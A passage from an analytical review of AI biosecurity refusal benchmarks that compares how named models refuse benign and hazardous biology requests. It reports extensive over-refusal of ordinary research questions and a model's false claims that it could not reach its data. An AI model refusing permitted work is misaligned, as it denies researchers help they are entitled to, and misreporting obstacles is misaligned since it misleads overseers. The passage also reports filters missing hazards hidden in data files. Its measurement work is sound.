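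Weidener and colleagues call the change "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement". They are right about the burden on legitimate users, but their benchmark could not have detected a safety improvement, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and every clear-cut one. A stricter filter might still stop more requests from people who disguise what they want, but the benchmark doesn't test this because it includes no disguised requests.

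Anthropic's next version, Opus 4.8, partly reversed the change. VibeCodingScientist (2026) reported in *Add Claude Opus 4.8 (post-v1.1, rotated v1.3 council)*, a 29 May update on the project's code page, that it refused 57% of benign prompts and all the clear-cut ones, for a J of 0.43. That score is better than Opus 4.7's but well below Opus 4.6's.

### Partial compliance

Counting only refusals means counting every other reply as an answer, which can badly misrepresent a model that hedges. The next table divides replies to dual-use prompts into all five classes.

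| Model | Full answer | Partial compliance | Redirection | Outright refusal | Off-topic or cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 16.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 81.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.2% | 64.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

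Grok and Gemini gave full answers equally often. Grok refused nearly all the other requests, while Gemini usually addressed the task but left out substantial parts of it. Counting these partial answers as refusals would raise Gemini's refusal rate on dual-use requests from 17.0% to 81.3%, almost the same as Grok's. Whether Gemini is much less careful than Grok therefore depends on what its partial answers contained.

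Weidener and colleagues did not grade the content of the answers, which they plan to study separately. They say partial answers ranged from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards related, harmless information. A biologist might get most of what they wanted from one partial answer and nothing usable from another.

Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least 10%. The judges recorded a safety-related reason for only 175 of those models' 540 partial answers (32.4%). They could also record other reasons, such as missing information or the model's claim that it couldn't do the task. Across the 18 models whose replies the original three judges sorted, partial answers were somewhat more common for benign proteins (18.0%) than for dual-use ones (13.5%). This may be partly because models refuse requests about risky proteins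 outright, but many partial answers clearly have nothing to do with danger.

### Why Claude refused so much more

The largest differences in the test were between developers. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Claude as for other companies' models, after adjusting for the task and the risk tier.

The odds ratio of 21 combines the tiers and compares odds, not refusal rates, so it does not mean that Claude models refused 21 times as many requests. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Claude models refused 43.8% of benign prompts, which is odds of 0.78, and the other models refused 12.9%, which is odds of 0.15. The odds ratio for benign prompts is therefore about 5, although Claude models refused only 3.4 times as often. On borderline prompts, where the refusal rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, the odds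 ratio is about 68.

The paper gives two 95% confidence intervals for the estimate. The first, 14.6 to 30.3, accounts for similarity among replies to the same prompt. The second, 5.7 to 77.6, accounts for similarity among replies from the same model. The wider interval is the better guide because the comparison is between four Claude models and 14 others, however many replies each model gave. Even that interval may be too narrow if the four Claude models shared a filter.

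Claude refused every dual-use prompt, which also causes a technical problem because the odds of an event that always happens are infinite. Leaving out the dual-use tier lowers the odds ratio to 12.9, with a wider interval of 3.4 to 48.6. RefusalBench describes this estimate as easier to interpret, but its abstract leads with 21. Claude refused more often on either estimate.

The developer's country did not explain the differences. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 both come from Chinese companies, but one refused 94.6% of all prompts and the other 0.6%. With so few models, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between countries.

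### Evidence that the filter refused

Weidener and colleagues argue that the access path, rather than the models, produced Claude's refusals. As evidence, they point out that 2,218 of Claude's 2,223 strict refusals (99.8%) carry the same reason code, "safety policy", and they infer that Claude was using a few standard refusal messages. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team's rules assigned that code to any reply that a filter blocked automatically, without sending it to the judges. The uniformity therefore comes largely from the coding.

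The form of the refusals is more convincing evidence that Anthropic's filters produced most of them. According to VibeCodingScientist, Claude's refusals arrived with a stop code and no text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers, explains that the filters produce that stop code, while the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text.

The team first reached the models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, but found that Bedrock blocked all protein-engineering prompts for Claude, including those about harmless human proteins. So on 8 May it switched to OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests to Anthropic. If Bedrock blocked everything, as the project's notes describe, Opus 4.6 would have had a J of 0 there instead of 0.667.

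The same model can also temporarily have different filters on different services. When Anthropic updated its biology filter for the Fable models in August, the change reached its own apps and developer platform first and was due to reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services later.

A smaller experiment supports the same explanation. The team gave five models 36 of the prompts under four other system prompts. One told the model to decline anything that might help someone make a harmful biological agent. With that prompt, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from almost nothing to 86.7%, and Mistral Large 3's rose to 35.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused between 94.4% and 100% of prompts throughout, and both Claude models tested refused every borderline and dual-use prompt whatever the instructions. A filter that works separately from the model would produce this pattern.

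Another system prompt said that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then refused 61.7% of benign prompts, up from 41.7%. With only 60 replies behind each figure, the confidence intervals overlap, so the rise could be chance, but there was no sign that vouching for the user reduced refusals.

These results also limit what the main test can show about models other than Claude. If one instruction can move Nova Pro from the bottom of the table to near the top, its score applies only to the neutral prompt used in the test. A company building a product on Nova Pro would write its own instructions and could get very different behaviour.

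### Definitions and judges

The paper defines its main measure in more than one way. Its methods section counts a strict refusal as an outright refusal or a reply that was off-topic or cut short. The results section counts outright refusals and redirections, and the supplement describes the main test as counting all three. The choice makes no difference to Claude's 100% on dual-use prompts, but it changes other models' figures:

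| Dual-use refusals under each definition | Methods section | Results section | Supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.0% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

The problem is clearest for DeepSeek R1, whose benign refusal rate is 0.4% in the results section but 11.9% in the supplement, probably because the higher figure includes off-topic or unfinished replies. Using the supplement's figures would move its J from −0.004 to about −0.07, which is still close to zero, so the definitions affect individual rates more than the overall ranking.

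By 29 May, OpenRouter no longer offered the NVIDIA judge, and Amazon had cut off the team's access to the Cohere judge, Command R+, after more than 30 days without use. The team replaced the NVIDIA judge with Microsoft's Phi-4 and switched to OpenRouter for Command R+. The leaderboard carries a warning that two of the three judges differ from the original panel, though the Cohere judge kept its name and changed only its access path.

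For Opus 4.8, the new panel's average agreement was 0.955, close to the original panel's 0.975. VibeCodingScientist noted in *Add Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B (post-v1.1, rotated v1.3 council)* (2026) that agreement fell to 0.806 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which ranks second on the leaderboard. Claude's scores are less sensitive to changes in the panel because judges have nothing to interpret when a reply is blocked.

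An unreliable judge model can greatly distort the measured refusal rate. In the experiment with other system prompts, the team had to use a substitute panel, and one of its members, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of the replies it graded as non-responsive, though many were long technical answers. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of prompts when the team counted non-responsive replies as refusals, but 15.0% when it left them out. The team found the fault by reading the replies, and a study that didn't check its judges could have published the larger figure.

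### Risk by organism, and who set the rules

The tiers are easy to reproduce because they sort proteins by source, and anyone can look up whether an organism is on a list. But the lists do not record what a researcher wants to do, so a model that helped a scientist design an antivenom would score lower on the paper's main version of J. Claude refused every request in that tier, which may include many it should have answered.

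Weidener and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the borderline tier, saying that only independent experts could separate justified refusals from excessive ones. The same reservation applies to the dual-use tier, because its prompts also describe legitimate research. Few people would argue that a chatbot should refuse to help with an ordinary human protein, so the benign tier's refusal rates of 76.6% for Opus 4.7 and 91.5% for Kimi K2.6 are the benchmark's clearest evidence of over-refusal.

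The authors work for a company in the field, and companies that use AI for biology benefit when chatbots refuse fewer scientific requests. Their measure, J, suits that interest because it weighs over-refusal as heavily as missed danger, though academic researchers use it too. The team has published the 141 main prompts and the judges' labels, so readers who are wary of that interest can recalculate the paper's scores with different definitions or weights. The leaderboard is harder for outsiders to check because its version of J depends on the 15 clear-cut prompts, whose text the team keeps private to prevent misuse.

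## BioTIER: 542 expert-written questions put to 52 models

RefusalBench sorts requests by the source of a protein, whereas SecureBio asked specialists to judge each question individually. Marshall and colleagues published the resulting benchmark, BioTIER, in July 2026, with results for 52 models from ten developers.

### Three sets of questions

The team sorted the questions by who should get an answer.

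| Set | Questions | General public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe Avoidance:** a narrow range of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern:** research knowledge open to misuse | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| **Related Biology:** harmless biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Answer | Answer |

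A chatbot open to the public should therefore refuse the 398 restricted questions and answer the 144 permitted ones. For the catastrophe set, Marshall and colleagues also recommend removing the underlying information from training data.

Fifteen specialists with PhDs in virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields wrote every question by hand. Each question went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the specialists wrote more questions to fill them. They varied the tone, length and directness of the questions and deliberately named no organism in some, so a model that reacts only to alarming words should do badly.

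Questions were not sorted simply by whether they concerned an organism or toxin on an official control list. Of the 398 restricted questions, 174 concern a listed agent, and 92 of those are ones that verified researchers may ask.

Experts sorted the questions carefully and by consensus, but Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting involves subjective judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The dual-use set includes general methods that many virologists use routinely. If a public chatbot refused a graduate student's question about one of them, BioTIER would count the refusal as correct.

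The main score also combines the two restricted sets, so it is unsuitable for evaluating products that only verified researchers can use. A model that perfectly followed the recommended policy for those researchers would refuse 249 of the 398 restricted questions and score 63%. A public chatbot that wrongly answered more than a third of those questions could get the same score.

Another weakness is that the permitted questions tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the restricted ones, so a model could tell them apart partly by style. RefusalBench prevents this by changing only the protein.

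### From reply to score

The team put each question to each model ten times through the developer interface, using the highest reasoning setting available to the public. That produced 5,420 replies per model, or about 282,000 in all. It scored each reply in a fixed order:

1. If the interface reported that a safety filter had stopped the reply, the team recorded a refusal.
2. If the reply contained text, three judge models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether it included the substance of what the user had asked for. Warnings attached to an answer made no difference, and the majority decided.
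3. If the reply was empty but the team could recover the model's reasoning, the judges applied the same test to the reasoning.
4. If both were empty, the team recorded a refusal.

The last two steps are debatable. A user who received an empty reply got no help, whatever the model's reasoning contained. A technical fault could also be mistaken for a refusal.

This yes-or-no scoring ignores the quality of the answers, so Marshall and colleagues describe the score as an upper limit on the information a user could get, not as a measure of uplift.

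The models had no tools, and each question opened a new conversation, so BioTIER cannot show whether a model eventually complies when a user persists. Persistence mattered a great deal in Cisco's red-team test. BioTIER also did not test other languages or attempts to get around the safeguards.

### Refusal rates by developer

Refusal rates on restricted questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives results from each model's first run, between April and June 2026.

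| Developer | Recent larger models | Smaller or older models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 4.6: 96.4%; Opus 4.7: 95.5%; Opus 4.8: 94.9% | Haiku 4.5: 41.1%; Sonnet 4: 28.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 80.2% | Grok 4.1 Fast: 77.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 73.3%; GPT-5.5: 67.2% | GPT-5 mini: 46.9%; GPT-4 series: about 11–26% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 45.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 54.3%; Gemini 2.5 series: about 9–12% |
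| Z.ai | GLM 5.2: 33.4% | |
| Mistral | Three models: 9.1–10.2% | |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: under 30% | V3.1: 5.6% |

OpenAI's and Google's newer models refused far more often than the previous generation. But models across the industry rarely agreed on what to refuse, and only 10 of the 398 restricted questions were refused by every model in at least seven of ten runs. Kimi K2.6, which refused nearly everything in RefusalBench, refused fewer than 30% of the restricted questions.

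Models from the same developer can differ widely in how often they refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored above 90%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused less than half as often. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that Anthropic applies its strictest protections to its most capable models. That would also explain why Claude Opus 4 scored above 90% and Sonnet 4, from the same generation, only 28.1%.

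OpenAI's refusal rates track model size less closely. The full GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the restricted questions, GPT-5 mini 46.9% and the still smaller GPT-5 nano 59.6%. Lighter safeguards on a small model are defensible if it knows too little to help much, but BioTIER does not test what the models know.

### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Among these models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the largest share of the restricted questions, 47.1%, which is less than half the rate of the strictest closed model. The smaller GPT-oss 20B came next with 37.1%.

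This gap limits what one company can achieve by refusing strictly. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 questions in at least four of ten runs. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Someone refused by Claude would usually get an answer from another model, so Marshall and colleagues argue that developers need a shared minimum standard.

Their argument depends on the permissive model being about as capable as the strict one. SecureBio cites an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. If so, closed models' refusals would protect only briefly. But DeepSeek-V3.1 is well behind the newest closed models, and its answers may be worse than the ones Claude withholds. Nobody graded the answers, so BioTIER cannot show how much a person loses when Claude refuses.

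### Over-refusal near the boundary

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the permitted questions. Anthropic's strictest models were the main exceptions. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, while the company's other strict models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

SecureBio describes these refusals mainly as errors of judgement at the edge of risk. Ten of the 24 permitted themes deliberately sit close to that edge, with harmless questions on subjects such as epidemiology and laboratory safety rules. Each theme has six questions, so 60 of the 144 are near the boundary. The paper's breakdown of the questions that the two strictest models refused in at least seven of ten runs gives these rates:

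| Permitted questions refused | Near the boundary (60) | Other biology (84) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

The refusals cluster near the boundary, but both models also refused about one in ten ordinary biology questions, including several on protein engineering. SecureBio's description fits most of the errors but doesn't explain the refusals of ordinary questions.

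A separate analysis of which questions each model refused supports the same conclusion. How much the models refused overall accounted for 61% of the variation between them, and the kind of question they refused accounted for another 10%. Claude refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones more often than other developers' models did. A student trying to understand a subject is more likely to ask a conceptual question than someone trying to carry out a procedure is.

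The large share of boundary questions makes BioTIER a demanding test, but it also inflates the over-refusal rate that a typical user would experience. Boundary questions make up 42% of the permitted set and surely a much smaller share of everyday biology questions. If they made up 2%, Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate would be

*0.02 × 38% + 0.98 × 12% ≈ 12%*

which is about half the 24% it refused in the test.

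This correction works only for a model that mostly refuses questions near the boundary. In the small anonymous test, Fable 5's filter at launch blocked school biology at least as readily as virology, so BioTIER's mix of questions might not have overstated how often the model refuses.

### What a refusal rate means when hazards are rare

BioTIER contains nearly three restricted questions for every permitted one. Real traffic contains a few hazardous requests among a very large number of harmless ones, so the same pair of error rates would give users a different mix of errors than it does on the benchmark.

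Take a hypothetical million biology requests, of which 100 are hazardous. A chatbot refuses 95% of the hazardous requests and 2% of the rest.

| | Requests | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| All others | 999,900 | about 20,000 | about 980,000 |

The share of refusals that are correct is

*d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))*

where *h* is the share of requests that are hazardous, *d* is the share of hazardous requests refused and *f* is the share of other requests refused. Here it comes to 0.5%. For each hazardous request the chatbot stops, it turns away about 210 people who should have had an answer.

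On BioTIER, the same chatbot would refuse about 378 of the restricted questions and 3 of the permitted ones, so 99% of its refusals would be correct. This figure differs only because the mix of restricted and permitted requests is different, as both error rates are the same as before.

Suppose the developer in this example tightened the safeguards until they caught 99% of hazardous requests, and wrongful refusals rose from 2% to 3%. The chatbot would stop 4 more hazardous requests and turn away 10,000 more legitimate users. That could be worthwhile if it prevented a catastrophe, but the developer should know that it is wrongly refusing 2,500 more users for each extra hazardous request stopped. Cutting wrongful refusals from 2% to 0.1% would spare about 19,000 users without letting any more hazardous requests through.

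A test with 144 permitted questions is too small to guide that kind of work. Even if the questions were a random sample of ordinary requests, a model that answered all of them could still have a wrongful refusal rate of up to about 2%, at 95% confidence. That would mean turning away up to about 20,000 people in the hypothetical million. The many models that scored between 98% and 100% may therefore differ much more in practice than their scores do.

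The example leaves out researchers who ask dual-use questions for good reasons. If they sent 5,000 of the million requests and the chatbot refused 95% of those too, it would turn away another 4,750 legitimate requests. BioTIER would score all of those refusals as correct, because its policy is based on the assumption that such researchers can get verified access elsewhere.

### How refusals changed between May and July

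On 2 July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models, using the same questions and scoring, and found that three had changed substantially.

| Share of restricted questions refused | First run | 2 July | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% (28 May) | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% (12 May) | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% (11 May) | 52.3% | −14.9 |
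| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% (11 May) | 73.5% | +28.0 |

This is safeguard drift, in which a deployed model's refusals change over time while its name stays the same. Chance cannot explain changes of this size. Each run included 3,980 replies to restricted questions, and even if a coin toss had decided whether the model refused each one, two runs would seldom have differed by more than about 2 percentage points.

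A new or stricter provider filter almost certainly caused Gemini's change. All its refusals in May were ordinary text from the model, but nearly all in July were blocks at the developer interface. The paper also found shifts between filter blocks and model refusals in the other two models that changed.

Gemini's improvement is the best evidence in the paper that a developer can reduce under-refusal without increasing over-refusal. After Google's change, Gemini refused 74% of the restricted questions, up from 46%, while all four models' answer rates on the permitted questions stayed within about 2 points of their first results. This is some evidence that Claude's high refusal rate doesn't require over-refusal. But Claude refused 95% of the restricted questions, and going from 74% to 95% may be harder than going from 46% to 74%.

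### What drift does to a dated comparison

In May, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the restricted questions was 22 percentage points higher than Gemini's. On 2 July, Gemini's was 21 points higher than GPT-5.5's. Comparing Gemini's May rate with GPT-5.5's July rate would misleadingly put them only 7 points apart.

BioTIER's own ranking has a milder form of this problem, because the first runs took place between 6 April and 24 June. The team tested GPT-5.4 on 8 April and GPT-5.5 on 11 May. GPT-5.5 scored 6 points lower, but OpenAI could have changed its filters between those dates, so the difference may not come from the models. Larger gaps are more reliable. SecureBio has recorded no drift large enough to bring Mistral's models, at about 10%, near Claude's 95%.

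Meta's April test, described earlier, is a rough check on SecureBio's results because it used a 501-question version of BioTIER. Meta's scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were within 2 points of SecureBio's, but its score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61.5%, was 16 points above SecureBio's May result. The two teams may have accessed Gemini in different ways or tested it while its safeguards were changing, but the published scores don't show which.

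SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports more drift. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the permitted questions on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while refusing about 99% of the restricted ones both times. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the restricted questions in early October and about 80% in early November. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks at the developer interface.

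The autumn results also make one of the paper's conclusions outdated. In July, the lowest score on permitted questions was 76.3%, and SecureBio could reasonably call over-refusal a problem of a minority of models. Most models still answer nearly all the permitted questions, but over-refusal has become much more severe in at least one leading model. Opus 5.5 refused more than 40% of the permitted questions even after its improvement.

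For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested versions of the same OpenAI model with different safeguards and found very different refusal rates. A developer can produce a similar change overnight by adjusting a filter after launch, and the figures it published on launch day will then be out of date.

Each score should therefore come with its test date, and models can be ranked fairly only if they are tested close together in time. Repeated testing matters most for closed models, because their developers can change them without notice. A downloaded model's weights stay the same, but a company that hosts the model can still add or remove filters.

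### BioTIER in the Beam technical report

Other developers have begun to use the benchmark. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam. Reflection AI used all 542 questions but ran each three times instead of ten.

| | Restricted questions refused | Permitted questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 77.1% | 97.7–100% |
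| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 61.3% | 97.7–100% |
| Ten other models | 35.9% or less | 97.7–100% |

Muse Glimmer's 77.1% is well above 47.1%, the best open-weight result in SecureBio's paper. The gap between the best open-weight models and closed models has therefore probably narrowed, but most open-weight models still answer most restricted questions. Beam refused a slightly smaller share of the catastrophe set (62.9%) than of the dual-use set (67.3%), although under the taxonomy it should refuse more of the catastrophe set.

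Reflection AI also tested these models' practical knowledge of human pathogens, and all 13 scored above SecureBio's benchmark for human experts. This strengthens the argument that permissive open-weight models weaken the protection from strict closed ones, since the models that refuse least do know the subject. But answering exam questions is different from helping someone complete laboratory work, so the result does not settle the matter.

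GPT-oss 120B appears in both sets of results, and its scores differ by 14 points. Its weights cannot have changed between the tests, and running each question three times instead of ten would not move the average that far, so the judges are a more likely cause. Reflection AI's judges were Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-oss 120B, which were all among the models tested, so GPT-oss 120B helped grade its own replies. Differences in how the two teams hosted and configured the model may also have contributed.

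The difference is almost as large as the fall in GPT-5.5's score between May and July. If two laboratories reported such different scores for a closed model, a reader could easily mistake a change of judges for a change in the safeguards. SecureBio and Reflection AI could find out how much of the 14-point difference comes from the grading by having both sets of judges grade the same replies.

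## BioSecBench-Refusal and the re-test of Grok 4.6

BioTIER's questions are plain text, and the models answer them without tools. Biologists can also give an AI agent a folder of data and let it work through many steps. A request of this kind may look harmless until someone examines the files. BioSecBench-Refusal, published by Wintermute and colleagues in July 2026, tests whether agents notice hazards in the files and whether they refuse legitimate work.

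### Hazards hidden in the data

Fourteen specialists wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and linked each to a paper where it would have been relevant. In one, the agent has to design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. Routine tasks often include words that sound dangerous, such as "pathogen".

The other 46 tasks are fictional and hazardous. Their wording is ordinary, and the danger becomes clear only when the agent analyses the attached data. In the one example the team released, a user asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the attached file shows that the protein is a toxin.

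An agent has to recognise the toxin before it has a good reason to refuse, so these tasks test skill as well as caution. An agent that misses the toxin could still give useful advice, because many steps in producing a protein are the same whatever the protein does.

The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 combinations of model and agent software. It ran the Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code, the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, and all ten models in a program called PI. Each combination attempted every task three times, for 5,136 runs. The team counted the 509 runs that left no usable output as not blocked, so the published refusal rates may be slightly too low.

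Wintermute and colleagues identified provider-filter blocks by looking for each developer's standard message or stop code. They then used a judge model to find model refusals in the remaining runs. They do not report how often the judge agreed with human readers.

### Routine work refused more often than hidden hazards

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused most often on both sets. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, and the gap widened as the tasks' biosafety level rose from 1 to 3. Level 4, the highest, had too few tasks to show whether the pattern continued.

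If one Opus combination had both of the highest rates, its Youden's J would be 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12. Claude refused every dual-use request in *RefusalBench*, where the prompts identified the risky protein. In BioSecBench-Refusal, even the strictest combination let through 38% of the hazardous tasks. A filter that is very strict when users name a danger can therefore still miss many dangers that users hide.

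The design of the tasks partly explains why agents refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Many routine tasks contain alarming words, while the specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid them, so a filter that relied on vocabulary would do badly. It would stop more dangerous requests outside the benchmark, where some are openly dangerous. The results are good evidence that filters are weak against disguised requests, but they do not show how often filters miss dangerous requests in general.

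### What the correlation of 0.91 can show

Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones. The correlation between the two rates was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the wording of the requests triggered both kinds of refusal. The hazardous tasks also contained technical phrases, such as "DNA assembly" and "protein expression", that a filter might associate with risk.

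The correlation alone does not establish this. It would also be high if some developers were simply stricter than others, as in this invented example:

| | Routine tasks refused | Hazardous tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2% | 62% |
| Agent B | 7% | 67% |
| Agent C | 17% | 77% |
| Agent D | 32% | 92% |

The correlation here is exactly 1, although all four agents distinguish well between the two sets. A correlation across agents measures whether agents that are strict on one set are also strict on the other, not whether any agent can tell the sets apart.

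The 16 combinations are also not independent. Half of them use Claude models, and models from the same developer may share a filter, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between four companies.

The higher refusal rates on routine tasks are better evidence that wording matters, but a developer's policy could also explain them. Anthropic, for example, chose to keep blocking virology and toxicology on its Fable models. A filter built on a similar policy would block an antivenom task because of its subject, even if it correctly classified the purpose as medical.

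Researchers could test these explanations by changing one part of a task at a time. If they replaced a harmless protein file with a toxin file without changing the request, a system that analysed the biology should refuse only the toxin version. If they kept the file and rewrote the request in less alarming language, a system that relied on vocabulary should refuse less often. Wintermute and colleagues did not run either experiment.

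### Where agents' refusals come from

Provider filters produced most of the refusals. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks the filter let through (4 ÷ 60).

LatchBio, a partner in the benchmark, later found the same pattern in a larger set of runs. In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues gave agents 111 tasks that involved using published experimental data to work out what viruses, bacteria and toxins do. They tested 22 combinations of model and agent software, again with three runs per task.

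| Developer | Runs refused | Share of refusals from provider filters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31.4% | 99.4% |
| Anthropic | 24.6% | 100% |
| Google | 3.9% | 97.4% |
| xAI | 0.7% | 0% |

xAI's Grok models refused only 9 of 1,332 runs, and the model made the decision every time. The table does not count blocks on a single step if the agent was able to continue, which sometimes happened with Grok.

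The agent software also affected the results. Claude Opus 5 refused 17% of runs in Claude Code but 9% in another program, Mini-SWE-Agent. The two programs give the model different tools and instructions, so a filter may see different text even when the user's request is the same.

Refusals can also make an agent look more skilled than it is. On tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 100% of those it attempted in PI and 58% of those it attempted in Claude Code. In PI, it had refused tasks that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. When Wang and colleagues counted refusals as failures, the scores were 38% in PI and 36% in Claude Code.

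### Asking the agent to judge the task

Wintermute and colleagues also ran a second version of their test, in which the agent only had to accept or refuse each task and choose its reasons from a fixed list. They told it that the task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern. A refusal of a hazardous task counted as correct only if at least one reason matched those a human reviewer had chosen. This makes lucky refusals less likely to count. In the ordinary version, a filter could block a hazardous task because of a harmless phrase and still get full credit.

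GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of hazardous tasks in this version, compared with 13% when they were asked to do the work. Wintermute and colleagues call the improvement preliminary because filters blocked so many requests that few reached the models. Each combination also made only 138 attempts at the hazardous tasks, so 13% is about 18 refusals and 19.6% is about 27. Chance could produce that difference even if every attempt were independent.

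The agents may also simply have become more suspicious. When asked to judge routine tasks in PI, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of them, compared with 4% in the ordinary version. The filter blocked another 40% in PI, so the model refused about a third of the routine tasks that reached it, up from 7%. A developer that added a review step like this could stop many more legitimate tasks for a small gain in safety.

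Wintermute and colleagues nevertheless expect developers to move from screening words to having agents analyse the biology. Two months later, LatchBio announced that one model was already doing this well.

### How Grok 4.6 improved after its release

xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026. LatchBio's *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model* describes tests run the day after the release, but these measured the model's ability in biology, not its refusals. LatchBio also tested early versions on BioSecBench-Refusal at some point, though its announcements do not include their scores.

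On 1 September LatchBio reported that the version of Grok 4.6 then available was the best model it had tested on the benchmark, and a significant improvement on the earlier versions. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published the same day, reports that Grok refused 59.2% of hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of routine ones, and that no other model scored above 50% on both.

According to LatchBio, nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model, not a filter. Grok detected when a user's cover story did not fit the attached file, and it identified a virus in a deliberately mislabelled file. Its responses also depended on what the work would produce. It helped with tasks aimed at neutralising toxins but declined tasks aimed at redesigning them.

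Neither company explained what had changed. LatchBio calls the new version a "checkpoint", which usually means a saved copy of a model's weights. Since the refusals also came from the model, xAI probably retrained it or changed its standing instructions. xAI's announcement compares the result with Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 but not with the earlier versions of Grok 4.6, so someone who read only the announcement would not learn that a model with the same name had recently done worse.

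### How good the new scores are

An agent that refused half of all tasks at random would score about 50% on both measures, so Grok's 59.2% and 64.8% are a modest success. If Grok refused every routine task it failed to complete, its Youden's J is 0.592 − 0.352 = 0.24, which is much better than the negative scores of most combinations in the original test. Grok still helped with about four in ten hidden hazards, although xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) had reported a 100% refusal rate for dangerous biology requests in the company's own test.

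With only 46 hazardous tasks, the 95% margin of error on Grok's 59.2% refusal rate is about 14 percentage points if each task counts once. The rate on a new set of similar tasks could therefore be below 50%.

Some of the failures on routine tasks may not have been refusals. In LatchBio's August tests, more than 10% of Grok's runs included a false statement that it could not access its data, sometimes after it had listed the files. If the later version still did this and the judge model misclassified those statements as refusals, Grok would score lower on routine tasks and higher on hazardous ones.

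### What the combined score rewards

The claim that Grok performed best rests on a score that combines the two results. The companies describe this score differently. LatchBio calls it a "weighted sum", while xAI calls it a "trial-weighted harmonic mean". If the weights follow the number of tasks in each set, the two formulas are

*weighted sum = (61 × C + 46 × R) / 107*

*weighted harmonic mean = 107 / (61 / C + 46 / R)*

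where *C* is the share of routine tasks completed and *R* is the share of hazardous tasks refused. The choice makes little difference to Grok, but it matters a great deal for an agent that does well on only one set. The other agents in this table are invented:

| | Routine completed | Hazardous refused | Weighted sum | Weighted harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 64.8% | 59.2% | 62.4% | 62.3% |
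| Permissive agent | 95% | 13% | 59.7% | 25.6% |
| Agent that accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Agent that refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 43.0% | 0% |

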